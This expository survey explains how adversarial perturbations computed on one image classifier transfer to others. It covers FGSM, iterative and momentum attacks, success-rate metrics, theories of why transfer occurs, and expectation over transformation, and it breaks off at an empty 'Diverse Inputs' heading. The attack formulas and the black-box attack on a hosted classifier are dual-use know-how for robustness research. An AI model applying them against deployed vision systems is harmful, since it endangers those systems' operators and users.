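# Transfer of Adversarial Perturbations Between Neural Networks, and How Random Input Transformations Improve It

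## What is a transferred perturbation, and how is its success measured?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model err. In the most studied case, the input is a photograph, the model is an image classifier, and the change is too faint to alter what object a person sees. Computing such a change normally requires access to the model's internals. Some perturbations also cause errors in models that were not used to compute them, including models with a different architecture and different training data. Researchers call this transfer. It matters for security because someone who cannot inspect a system can compute perturbations on their own model and then try them on the system. Transfer is unreliable, however, and a method that works almost every time on the model used to compute the perturbations may work on one image in seven on another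 model. Much of the research since the first report in 2013 has tried to raise that rate. One productive approach applies random changes to the image, such as resizing, shifting or rotating it, while computing the perturbation.

### Classifiers, gradients and budgets

A classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns one label from a fixed list. On ImageNet, the photograph collection that most of this research uses, the list has 1,000 labels. A neural network computes a score for each label, converts the scores into probabilities and returns the most probable label. The loss J(x, y) measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y, so it is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls.

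An attack uses gradients, as training does, but it changes the image to raise the loss instead of changing the network's weights to lower it. The input gradient, ∇ₓJ(x, y), has one number for every colour value of every pixel. Each number is the rate at which the loss would change if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network.

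A perturbation must stay within a budget, ε, because with unlimited changes one could simply swap the photograph for another. In the most common form, no pixel value may change by more than ε, which papers write as ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image and x′ is the perturbed one. Studies on ImageNet usually set ε to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values (16/255 after rescaling to the range 0 to 1), or about 6% of the range. Studies on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, often allow 25% or 30% of the range. A person can still read the digits after such changes because each pixel is more or less either ink or background. Because the budgets differ, success rates from the two settings are not directly comparable.

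An attacker computes the perturbation from the gradients of a surrogate model, then uses it against a target model, which many papers call the victim, without using the target's gradients. An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the model's internals, and black-box if the attacker can access the model only from outside. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, f(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if f(x′) equals a particular wrong label, called the chosen class, which the attacker fixes in advance.

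### The discovery, and the one-step method

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported both adversarial examples and their transfer. They used a slow optimiser to look for the smallest change that would flip a network's output, then fed the altered images to other networks. In one experiment, they split MNIST's 60,000 training images into two halves, trained two networks of different shapes on the first half, and trained a third network on the second half. Perturbations made for the first network caused the differently shaped network to misclassify 26.2% of test images, and the network trained on the second half to misclassify 5.9%. All three networks misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images.

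Those rates are modest, but they rose to 98% and 43% when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the same perturbations from an average size of about 0.06 to 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Random noise of size 0.1 produced error rates of only 2.8% and 2.7% in the same two networks, barely above the clean rate. This rules out the explanation that any disturbance of that size would confuse a network. The direction of the change matters, and separately trained networks are to some degree vulnerable to the same directions.

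A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed an explanation for why such directions exist and used it to derive an attack that needs far less computation. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x, then adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, the most damaging η changes every value by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of input values. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 input values, so many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output.

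Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same recipe to work on them, with the input gradient in place of the weights:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces each number in the gradient with its sign, +1 or −1. It computes one gradient and takes one step, which uses the entire budget. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%.

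### Attacks on models known only from outside

In earlier experiments on transfer, researchers controlled every network. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used transfer to attack a hosted system. MetaMind, a company with an online machine-learning service, trained a digit classifier on MNIST for them and gave them only its accuracy, 94.97%, and the labels it assigned to their inputs. The researchers trained a substitute network on those labels, computed FGSM perturbations on the substitute, and submitted the perturbed digits to the service. At ε = 0.3, the hosted classifier misclassified 84.24% of them.

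The substitute was a rather poor digit classifier, with an accuracy of 81.20%. A second substitute, which started from digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, reached only 67.00%, yet its perturbations misled the hosted classifier 78.72% of the time. A substitute therefore evidently need not match the target closely. The paper distinguishes the error rate on the substitute, which it calls the success rate, from the error rate on the hosted model, which it calls transferability.

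Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) then showed in *Transferability in Machine Learning* that perturbations also transfer between different kinds of classifier, not only between neural networks. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the digits perturbed using a logistic regression model, a simple linear classifier, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. Neural networks were the most resistant targets in that comparison, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the surrogate.

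The MetaMind attack still needed the target to label the substitute's training data. Most later work on ImageNet instead uses a publicly available surrogate trained independently on the same task, and involves the target only once the perturbation is finished. In this stricter sense of transfer, the choice of optimisation method starts to matter a great deal.

### Repeated steps and momentum

FGSM takes one long step on the assumption that the loss keeps rising in a straight line. Often it does not. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio proposed the obvious repair in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016): take many short steps and compute a fresh gradient before each one. Starting from x₀ = x, the iterated method, I-FGSM, repeats

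xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, and α is the step size. Clip moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 16, a pixel value that began at 100 must stay between 84 and 116, and one that began at 250 must stay between 234 and 255, because 255 is the maximum pixel value. A common setting is ten steps of 1.6 each. Together these can change a value by at most 16, so clipping only has to keep values within the valid pixel range. If the steps are larger or more numerous, clipping also enforces the limit ε. The same procedure with a random starting point near x is called projected gradient descent (PGD), as *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) notes.

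Iterating makes the attack much stronger on the surrogate and, awkwardly, weaker everywhere else. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, measured this on ImageNet with a budget of 16 and a network called Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Going from one step to ten raised the error rate on Inception-v3 from 72.3% to 100%, while the error rate on its close relative Inception-v4 fell from 28.2% to 22.8%. Their diagnosis was overfitting to the surrogate. Their remedy was to carry a running total of past gradients from step to step:

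gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

In MI-FGSM (momentum iterative FGSM), the running total g starts at zero. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step. At μ = 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 all past gradients count equally. The denominator is the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. Dividing by it puts every step's gradient on the same scale, which Dong and colleagues found necessary because gradient sizes varied so much between steps. If successive gradients have opposite signs at a pixel, their contributions offset each other in the total, and a single odd gradient cannot easily reverse the direction.

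With ten steps and μ = 1, MI-FGSM kept the 100% error rate on Inception-v3 and raised the rate on Inception-v4 to 48.8%, more than double that of plain iteration. Dong and colleagues varied μ from 0 to 2 and found the best transfer at around 1. MI-FGSM has become the standard starting point for later methods, including most that transform the image. A targeted version computes the loss for the chosen class and puts a minus sign before α in the update rule to reduce that loss.

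### Counting successes

The transfer success rate looks too simple to go wrong:

success rate = (number of perturbed images with f(x′) ≠ y) / (number of perturbed images)

where f is the target model. The trap is that the target makes mistakes on clean images as well. If it misclassifies 20% of a test set before anyone touches it, then a perturbation with no effect whatever scores about 20%. That share is the clean-error floor. Dong and colleagues avoided it by testing on 1,000 images that all seven of their models classified correctly, so every error in their results is one that the perturbation caused.

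The early MNIST results contain a good example of what happens otherwise. One of the networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested was a linear classifier which they had deliberately hobbled with a very strong penalty on its weights, and which got 21.2% of its unaltered training images wrong. Perturbations from the five other networks produced error rates on it of between 21.1% and 35.2%. Read as success rates these look respectable, and at the bottom of the range they amount to nothing at all. (Mild random noise gave 18.3%, less than the clean error, so the figures are probably good only to within a few points.)

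If the clean error is known, the raw rate can be roughly corrected for it. Assuming that images the target already misclassifies stay misclassified after the perturbation, the share of correct classifications that the perturbation overturned is (r − c) / (1 − c), where r is the raw rate and c is the clean error. This correction lowers the rate for the hobbled classifier from 24.8% to under 5%, but lowers the rate for the MetaMind attack only from 84.24% to about 83%. For a given clean error, the correction is larger when the raw rate is low, as it is when transfer is difficult.

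Other measures count different things. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow defined transfer as the number of inputs on which the target's output changes, f(x′) ≠ f(x), regardless of the correct label. This excludes inputs that the target gives the same wrong label before and after the perturbation, but includes those that switch from one wrong label to another. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, give a "fooling rate" Q/P, where P is the number of perturbed images that fool the surrogate and Q is the number of those that also fool the target. This separates failure to transfer from failure to fool the surrogate. It does not correct for the target's existing errors, since an image that the target always got wrong can still enter Q. The survey's glossary instead defines the fooling rate as the share of all images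 that the target misclassifies, so percentages from different papers may not be comparable even when the measure has the same name.

### The gap between surrogate and target

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents TransferAttack, a benchmark built to run more than a hundred published attacks under the same conditions. It is the most useful source on how well the basic methods currently perform. The test set has 1,000 ImageNet-style images. The perturbation budget is 16/255, and untargeted iterative attacks take ten steps of 1.6/255. The usual surrogate is ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network.

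A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so its early layers respond to local patterns such as edges and textures, which later layers combine. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and, from the first layer on, computes how much each patch should draw on every other patch. Besides ResNet-50, the benchmark includes three other convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four models that it groups as vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The figures are raw success rates, in per cent, for perturbations computed on ResNet-50.

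| Model | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 49.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 57.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2 | 33.6 | 53.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 | 37.4 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| PiT | 14.1 | 11.7 | 22.5 |
| Visformer | 18.7 | 14.4 | 26.2 |
| Swin | 19.4 | 15.7 | 28.1 |

The pattern that Dong and colleagues found in 2017 still holds. Moving from one step to ten doubles the error rate on the surrogate but lowers it on all seven other models. Adding momentum more than reverses that drop. Even so, the momentum attack fails on about one image in a thousand on ResNet-50, two in five on VGG-16 and six in seven on ViT. The budget is the same throughout, and every model is tested on the same perturbed images.

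The benchmark's formula counts every error against the correct label, so the rates can include mistakes that a network also makes on clean images. The adversarially trained network in the same benchmark errs on about 40% of the images under all three methods, which looks more like clean error than transfer. ViT's error rate under I-FGSM is only 7.5%. A perturbation that raises the loss on one network is unlikely to correct many mistakes on another, so ViT's clean error can hardly be much higher than that. Applying the correction above, we can estimate that MI-FGSM overturned somewhere between 8% and 14.5% of ViT's correct classifications.

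## Why does a perturbation fool some models and fail on others?

A perturbation can fool networks that were not used to compute it, yet mostly fail on other such networks. An explanation of transfer has to account for both facts. Some proposed explanations are based on the models' weights, some on the training data and some on the optimisation that produces the perturbation. All of them are easier to follow with an example simple enough to solve exactly.

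### A linear example

Suppose that the surrogate and the target are both linear classifiers that separate cats from dogs. The target computes a score, w·x + b, and returns "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Its gradient is the weight vector w, which is the same for every image. Take a picture of a cat with a score of 1, so that the margin is 1, and let w have length 2. The perturbation has length 1. (Length here means the square root of the sum of squares, so this budget limits the perturbation as a whole and not each pixel separately.)

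The attacker knows only the surrogate's weights, and the perturbation that does most damage to the surrogate points directly against them. If θ is the angle between the two models' weight vectors, the target's score falls by

2 × 1 × cos θ = 2 cos θ

The target's answer changes only if its score falls by more than the margin of 1, which requires cos θ above 0.5, or an angle below 60°. At 0° the score falls by 2, twice the margin. At 75° it falls by only about 0.52, so the target still returns "cat" even if the perturbation fools the surrogate. Doubling the perturbation's length would be just enough to change the target's answer.

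Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the same expression for models in general by treating the target's loss as a straight line near the image:

increase in loss ≈ ε × ‖∇ₓJ‖ × cos θ

Here ε is the budget, ‖∇ₓJ‖ is the length of the target's input gradient, and θ is the angle between the gradients of the two models. If the surrogate and the target are the same model, cos θ is 1. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that remains after transfer, and Demontis and colleagues call it gradient alignment. The approximation is good for small perturbations, or for models whose loss has little curvature.

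Under the per-pixel budget that most ImageNet studies use, the attack moves each pixel value by ε in the direction given by the sign of the surrogate's gradient. This helps the attack where the target's gradient has the same sign and hurts it where the sign is opposite. If all the target's gradient values were equally large and the signs agreed at 55% of them, the perturbation would have 10% of the effect of a white-box attack (55% minus 45%).

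Under this formula, transfer can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. The angle between two gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate, but the gradient length and margin are always the target's. Goodfellow and colleagues found such a gap on MNIST between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, meaning a network trained on perturbed inputs so that it resists them. Perturbations made on the ordinary network produced an error rate of 19.6% on the adversarially trained network, and the rate in the other direction was 40.9%.

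### Do separately trained networks have similar gradients?

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behavior of neural networks, and they used the same idea to explain transfer. A perturbation can fool the target model in a wide range of directions, as long as it is large enough and has a positive dot product with the gradient of the target model's loss. They also proposed that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. Because that classifier's weights change little from one training sample to another, the gradients of different models should be similar.

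If this is right, different models should often give the same wrong answer to a perturbed image. Goodfellow and colleagues computed FGSM perturbations on a deep network for MNIST digits and tried them on two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. The RBF network is strongly nonlinear because its units respond only to inputs near particular points. When the softmax classifier and the deep network both misclassified a digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the deep network, the figure was 54.3%.

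The hypothesis predicts the gap between the two models. The 54.3% agreement is harder to explain, because there are nine possible wrong labels and a model that is supposed to be nonlinear should presumably agree less often. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the RBF network has a strong linear component, though they claimed only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of the errors that models have in common. Another possibility is that some digits resemble each other, so that any classifier that misreads a perturbed "4" tends to label it "9".

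The premise that models have similar gradients looks much weaker on ImageNet. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues compared the gradient directions of several ImageNet networks and found them almost perpendicular for most images (cosines close to zero), even though untargeted perturbations transferred between the networks.

A near-zero cosine between two models' gradients doesn't rule out transfer, for three reasons. First, the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.0026 in absolute value for a colour image 224 pixels square, so a value that rounds to zero can still be many times larger than chance would give. Second, the cosine needed for transfer depends on how much of the perturbation budget a white-box attack needs. In the linear example it needs half the budget, so the threshold for cos θ is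 one half. If it needed a twentieth, a cosine of 0.05 would be enough. Third, the gradient at the original image describes the loss only very close to that image, and the perturbation moves some distance away from it.

That last point may be why the same study found much closer agreement between the networks' decision boundaries, the surfaces where a model's answer changes from one label to another. On a two-dimensional slice of image space around an example image, the boundaries of the different networks aligned very well. Liu, Chen and colleagues regard this as a partial explanation of untargeted transfer, though a two-dimensional slice is a very small sample of a space with 150,528 dimensions.

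### Shared directions and neighbouring boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured both things more systematically, though on much easier tasks. They first asked how many perpendicular directions lead to an error. In the linear example, a direction must have a cosine of at least 0.5 with the gradient to reach the boundary. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, and each direction that reaches the boundary contributes at least 0.25, so at most four fit. Doubling the perturbation's length lowers the required cosine to 0.25, so up to sixteen fit. Tramèr and colleagues used this calculation to construct as many perpendicular perturbations as possible for each image, then checked which of them fooled the surrogate and the target.

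In an experiment on two fully connected networks (networks without convolutions) trained on MNIST, an average of 44.28 directions fooled the surrogate with perturbations of length 5, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of these directions worked nearly as well, fooling the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. So the perturbations that transfer form a broad region, and an attacker does not have to find one exact perturbation.

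Other papers often repeat the figure of about 25 shared dimensions, but it applies to this one pair, in which the surrogate was a shallower version of the target. For two convolutional networks, the same method found 15.18 directions on the surrogate and only 2.24 that transferred. The perturbation budget was also large, since a perturbation of length 5 spread evenly over MNIST's 784 pixels changes each by about 18% of the range. The counts would rise or fall with the budget because the region has no sharp edge. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) similarly reports that, for single networks, the distance to the boundary increases smoothly from one dimension to the next, with most of the growth in the first few.

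Tramèr and colleagues measured how far apart the boundaries of different models lie. Starting from a test image, they moved in a straight line until one model changed its answer, continued until the other did, and compared the two distances. They did this in the direction of an adversarial example, of the nearest test image of another class, and of a random input. The models were a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. For most pairs, in all three kinds of direction, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first one. With two neural networks and the adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary lay at an average distance of 1.64 and the gap between the boundaries averaged 0.32, so a perturbation of length 5 goes well past both.

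This helps to explain why the size of a perturbation matters so much for transfer. A perturbation that stops just past the surrogate's boundary will fool only targets whose boundary is at least as close, while a larger one can also fool targets whose boundary is somewhat farther away. That would account for the jump in transfer that Szegedy and colleagues saw when they enlarged their smallest-possible perturbations.

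The gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger, however, when the surrogate was the support vector machine. Adversarial training of the target widened the average gap only from 0.32 to 0.63, which was too little to stop transfer. That result may not generalise far beyond 2017 and MNIST, because the basic attacks barely affected the adversarially trained ImageNet network in the 2026 benchmark.

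*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) presents a geometric theory of why adversarial examples are abundant. It estimates the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, the estimate was about 3,060, against roughly 20 for natural photographs of one class. A set that spans nearly all the dimensions of image space passes close to every image, so every such network has adversarial examples near all of them. This abundance does not settle whether they transfer, because the one nearest to a given photograph can differ between two networks unless the networks have something in common.

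### Fragile features in the data

Perturbations may transfer because different networks learn many of the same patterns from their training data. Ilyas and colleagues developed this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as any pattern in the input that helps to predict the label. Some features are robust, such as the shape of a dog's head. Non-robust features also predict the label on new photographs, but a small perturbation can reverse them. Although people don't notice these faint patterns, nothing in training for accuracy alone stops a network from using them. Because the patterns are in the data, networks trained on separate samples are likely to learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses them will fool every network that relies on them in a similar way.

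To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed training images towards a different class and relabelled them with that class. Many of the labels look wrong to a person, since a picture of a dog may be labelled "cat", and only the non-robust features match them. New networks trained on these images nevertheless learned to classify ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. An architecture that learns well from this training set should share many non-robust features with the network that produced the perturbations, so those perturbations should fool it more easily. Ilyas and colleagues report that their results support this prediction.

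Preetum Nakkiran replied that some adversarial examples are "just bugs", which exploit a quirk of one network and do not transfer. Both claims can be true, because a perturbation may partly reverse patterns that many networks use and partly exploit quirks of the surrogate. Its success on another model then depends on the balance between the two. Nakkiran's point rules out the strong version of the theory, that every adversarial perturbation works through predictive features of the data.

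Another objection is that the shared features may be less useful outside supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) took non-robust features that were useful in supervised learning and tested them under contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion models. The non-robust features were of little use under these methods, while robust features remained useful. The paper calls non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts". This would mean that two supervised classifiers share non-robust features partly because they are trained in the same way, and that perturbations should transfer less between models trained by different methods. However, the experiment measured how useful the features were and did not test whether perturbations transferred.

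Two experiments by Tramèr and colleagues test the role of the data more directly. The first used no surrogate model. For models that distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, they computed the average image of each digit and shifted every test image by a distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. The digits remained easy to read, with at most a faint trace of the other digit. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. A direction computed from the data alone therefore lowered the accuracy of all four models, although it was noticeably less effective on the convolutional network, whose layers do not preserve the direction well.

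In the second experiment, Tramèr and colleagues altered the data so that transfer would fail. On the original 3s and 7s, perturbations of length 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They then added a mark to two central pixels of every image, giving the pixels the same sign in a 7 and opposite signs in a 3. A quadratic model can identify the digit by multiplying the two values, but a linear model can't use the mark because neither pixel alone predicts the digit. After training on the marked images, both models were still easy to fool, but ordinary gradient perturbations fooled only the linear model, and changing the signs of the central pixels fooled only the quadratic model.

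This result is the clearest evidence that shared features cause transfer, because the two models had the same inputs and task and differed only in the features they relied on. It also disproves the general rule that any two accurate but fragile models must be vulnerable to the same perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether natural datasets ever separate models this clearly.

### Which pairs of models transfer well?

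The accounts so far explain why transfer happens at all. Demontis and colleagues tried to predict how much of it occurs between a given surrogate and target, using three quantities. The first two, the size of the target's input gradient and the alignment between the two models' gradients, come from the formula above. The third is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point across repeated training runs on different samples of the same kind of data. If that variance is large, a perturbation that produces a high loss on one trained surrogate may not do so on the next, let alone on the target.

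They tested these quantities on handwritten 8s and 9s. In each of ten repetitions, they trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on another 5,900, then perturbed 1,000 test images. The models included linear and nonlinear support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, and neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. Each model had a complex version and a simpler one, which usually had a stronger penalty on large weights.

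The simpler versions had smaller input gradients and were harder to fool as targets. When they were used as surrogates, their loss varied less between training samples and their perturbations transferred more successfully on average. Both differences were statistically significant for every type of model tested. Gradient alignment correlated significantly with the target's error rate under transfer divided by its error rate under a white-box attack, which is the ratio it should measure according to the formula. The main findings held in a second experiment on Android malware, where the attack added up to 30 features to each program. Surprisingly, surrogates trained on only 20% of the surrogate data produced similar error rates.

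Gradient size helps predict vulnerability only among models of the same type. The complex logistic classifier had the largest input gradients but was not the most vulnerable. More seriously, some transfer has nothing to do with the target's gradient. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, have no useful gradient, yet small perturbations computed on other models fooled them on the digit task. Demontis and colleagues found, for example, a tree that tested whether one pixel value was above 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which flipped the tree's output. On the malware task, where the attack changed only a few features, the forests were much more robust.

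The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and measuring alignment requires the gradients of both models, which someone attacking a closed system does not have. The system's owner does have access to its internals, and *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) suggests that owners test their models with both similar and dissimilar surrogates. It proposes measuring similarity with centred kernel alignment, which scores how alike two networks' internal responses to the same inputs are, from 0 to 1. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against each other. Cox and Bunzel propose the score as a proxy for the overlap between two models' adversarial regions, but they report no experiments of their own testing how well it reflects that overlap.

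### Overfitting to the surrogate

A better optimiser can produce worse transfer, which the explanations so far don't account for. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM was far stronger than FGSM on the surrogate but weaker on every other standard model. The models and their gradients at the original image are the same for both attacks, so the difference must come from the path the optimisation takes.

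The usual explanation treats the surrogate as a training set and the target as a test set. In the linear example, any perturbation can be split into a part along the target's gradient and a part perpendicular to it. Only the first part changes the target's score, but the second also uses up budget. I-FGSM recomputes the gradient at each step, so it follows the local shape of the surrogate's loss, including bumps that no other model has. Each step raises the surrogate's loss a little more, but nothing in the method keeps the perturbation effective on other models.

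Part of the drop may come from the size of the perturbation. FGSM changes almost every pixel value by the full 16. Under I-FGSM, a pixel value whose gradient sign flips between steps changes by less. For example, seven steps of 1.6 up and three down leave a change of 6.4. The iterated perturbation can therefore be considerably smaller overall at the same nominal budget, and size affects transfer. Consistent with this, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that almost all attacks designed for transfer produce more visible changes than plain PGD under the same per-pixel limit, on five measures of visibility.

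Momentum reduces the problem but does not remove it. Zhao and colleagues report that running more iterations can lower transfer for momentum attacks and related methods. An attack can also stop before it has converged, so comparing success rates at one fixed number of steps may make one method look better than it is and another look worse. They recommend plotting transfer against the number of iterations and comparing whole curves.

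If bumps in the surrogate's loss limit transfer, a smoother surrogate or a flatter peak should improve it, and two results suggest that they do. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) adjusts a surrogate to bring it closer to another model, after which its perturbations transfer better. The adjusted surrogate had a flatter loss around the perturbed images and smaller input gradients, especially at those images. (Small gradients are a sign of smoothness in the surrogate, but of resistance in the target.) The second result, from Wang and colleagues' benchmark, is for an attack called reverse adversarial perturbation, which searches for flat peaks. Before each step, it adds the small disturbance that lowers the surrogate's loss most, so it gains little from a sharp peak. It fooled VGG-16 on 87.8% of images, compared with 57.9% for the momentum attack, while the success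 rate on the surrogate did not change. It also does more computation per step, so flatness may not explain all of the improvement.

A bolder hypothesis, proposed by Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, is that the boundaries of different models partly agree near natural photographs, which occupy a thin region of the space of all possible pixel values, and diverge away from that region. Training pushes the models to agree only on photographs. In their account, repeated gradient steps carry the image out of the region, where crossing the surrogate's boundary is weak evidence of crossing the target's. Their method simplifies the image before computing each gradient, for instance by resizing it or reducing the number of colour levels, and improves the transfer of ten existing attacks. This result makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't confirm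 it, because resizing also blurs fine detail, which may itself be what hinders transfer.

The last idea concerns spatial frequency. Any image, and likewise any gradient with one number per pixel value, is a sum of patterns that vary at different rates across the picture. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, describe the surrogate's gradient as a mixture of a component that other models share and a component peculiar to the surrogate, and cite an earlier analysis that locates the peculiar part mostly in the high frequencies. They therefore filter the gradient before every step. A discrete cosine transform splits it into frequencies, and the filter multiplies each one by

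φ(d) = (1 − d)^p

where d runs from 0 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest, and p sets the strength of the filter. With p = 2, a frequency halfway along the scale keeps a quarter of its strength, and the highest disappears. An inverse transform then turns the result back into a gradient. The filter needs no information about the target, or even about the surrogate beyond its gradient, whereas averaging over random transformations suppresses surrogate-specific content less directly. Yuan and colleagues report better transfer than earlier attacks achieved, but their full method also changes the loss, so its overall success cannot show how much of the gain comes from removing high frequencies.

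## How does averaging over random transformations work, step by step?

Researchers first averaged over random transformations to keep a perturbation effective on one known model when someone turned the object or photographed it from another angle. Later methods use the same basic calculation to make perturbations transfer to other models, but with different transformations and usually far fewer samples.

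### Expectation over transformation

A perturbed image can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, as long as the camera faces the page almost squarely. Perturbations from standard attacks often stop working when the angle, distance or lighting changes. These attacks compute gradients for one exact grid of pixel values, and rotating the image by a few degrees replaces each value with a blend of neighbouring ones. The network then receives a different perturbation from the one the attack optimised.

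Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by putting the transformations inside the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), searches for a single image that the classifier assigns to a chosen class c on average over many random changes:

maximise E[ log P(c | t(x′)) ] subject to E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε

Here t is a transformation drawn at random from a distribution T, for example a rotation by a random angle. P(c | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c after the transformation, E is the average over all such draws, and d measures how different two images look. The budget ε therefore limits the average visible difference after transformation. An untargeted attack maximises the expected loss, E[ J(t(x′), y) ], and transfer methods start from this version.

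There are far too many possible rotations, shifts and lighting changes to compute the average exactly. It can be estimated, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. At each step the attack draws n transformations, computes a gradient through each one, and takes the mean:

∇ₓ E[ J(t(x′), y) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ J(tᵢ(x′), y)

The random error in this estimate shrinks with the square root of n, the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. Drawing new transformations at every step keeps the perturbation from adapting to one fixed set of transformed images.

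In their test on flat images, Athalye and colleagues rescaled each image by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotated it by up to 22.5° in either direction, shifted it, changed its brightness and added noise. They computed perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen target class, and tested each perturbation under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the network returned the target class 96.4% of the time.

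They then treated rendering a three-dimensional object as the transformation and optimised the colours on its surface, averaging over 40 poses per step. Poses took a lot of computation, so they could reuse up to 32 of the 40 from the previous step. Over 200 combinations of object and chosen class, the average success rate was 83.4%, with much more variation between cases. Finally, they 3D-printed a turtle and took 100 photographs of it from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of them, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2.

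None of these numbers measures transfer. Athalye and colleagues tested different views of an image on Inception-v3, the same network whose gradients they had used. Measuring transfer would require testing the same image on a different network. A perturbation that still works after rotation on one network might depend entirely on features specific to that network.

### A link between image size and transfer

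An early sign that the two problems are connected came from semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, studied DeepLab v2, a network that can process an image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and combine the results. They divided each model's accuracy score on perturbed images by its score on clean ones, so 100% means the attack did not lower the score, and lower values mean a stronger attack.

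With an iterative attack and a budget of 8, perturbations computed at full size cut the full-size score to 15.5% of its clean value. Perturbations computed at half size left it at 100.0%, although the network's weights were the same. Attacking the version that combines all three sizes cut the full-size score to 16.8% and the half-size score to 20.0%, almost as much as attacks computed at each size alone did.

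Averaging over sizes almost solved transfer between sizes, but it only slightly improved transfer between architectures. A different segmentation network, FCN8, kept 74.1% of its clean score under the multi-size perturbations, compared with 80.3% under perturbations computed at full size only and 26.4% under an attack using FCN8's own gradients. A later method described in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer* (2021) changes the scale during the optimisation, and its perturbations also work at several scales.

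### Diverse Inputs

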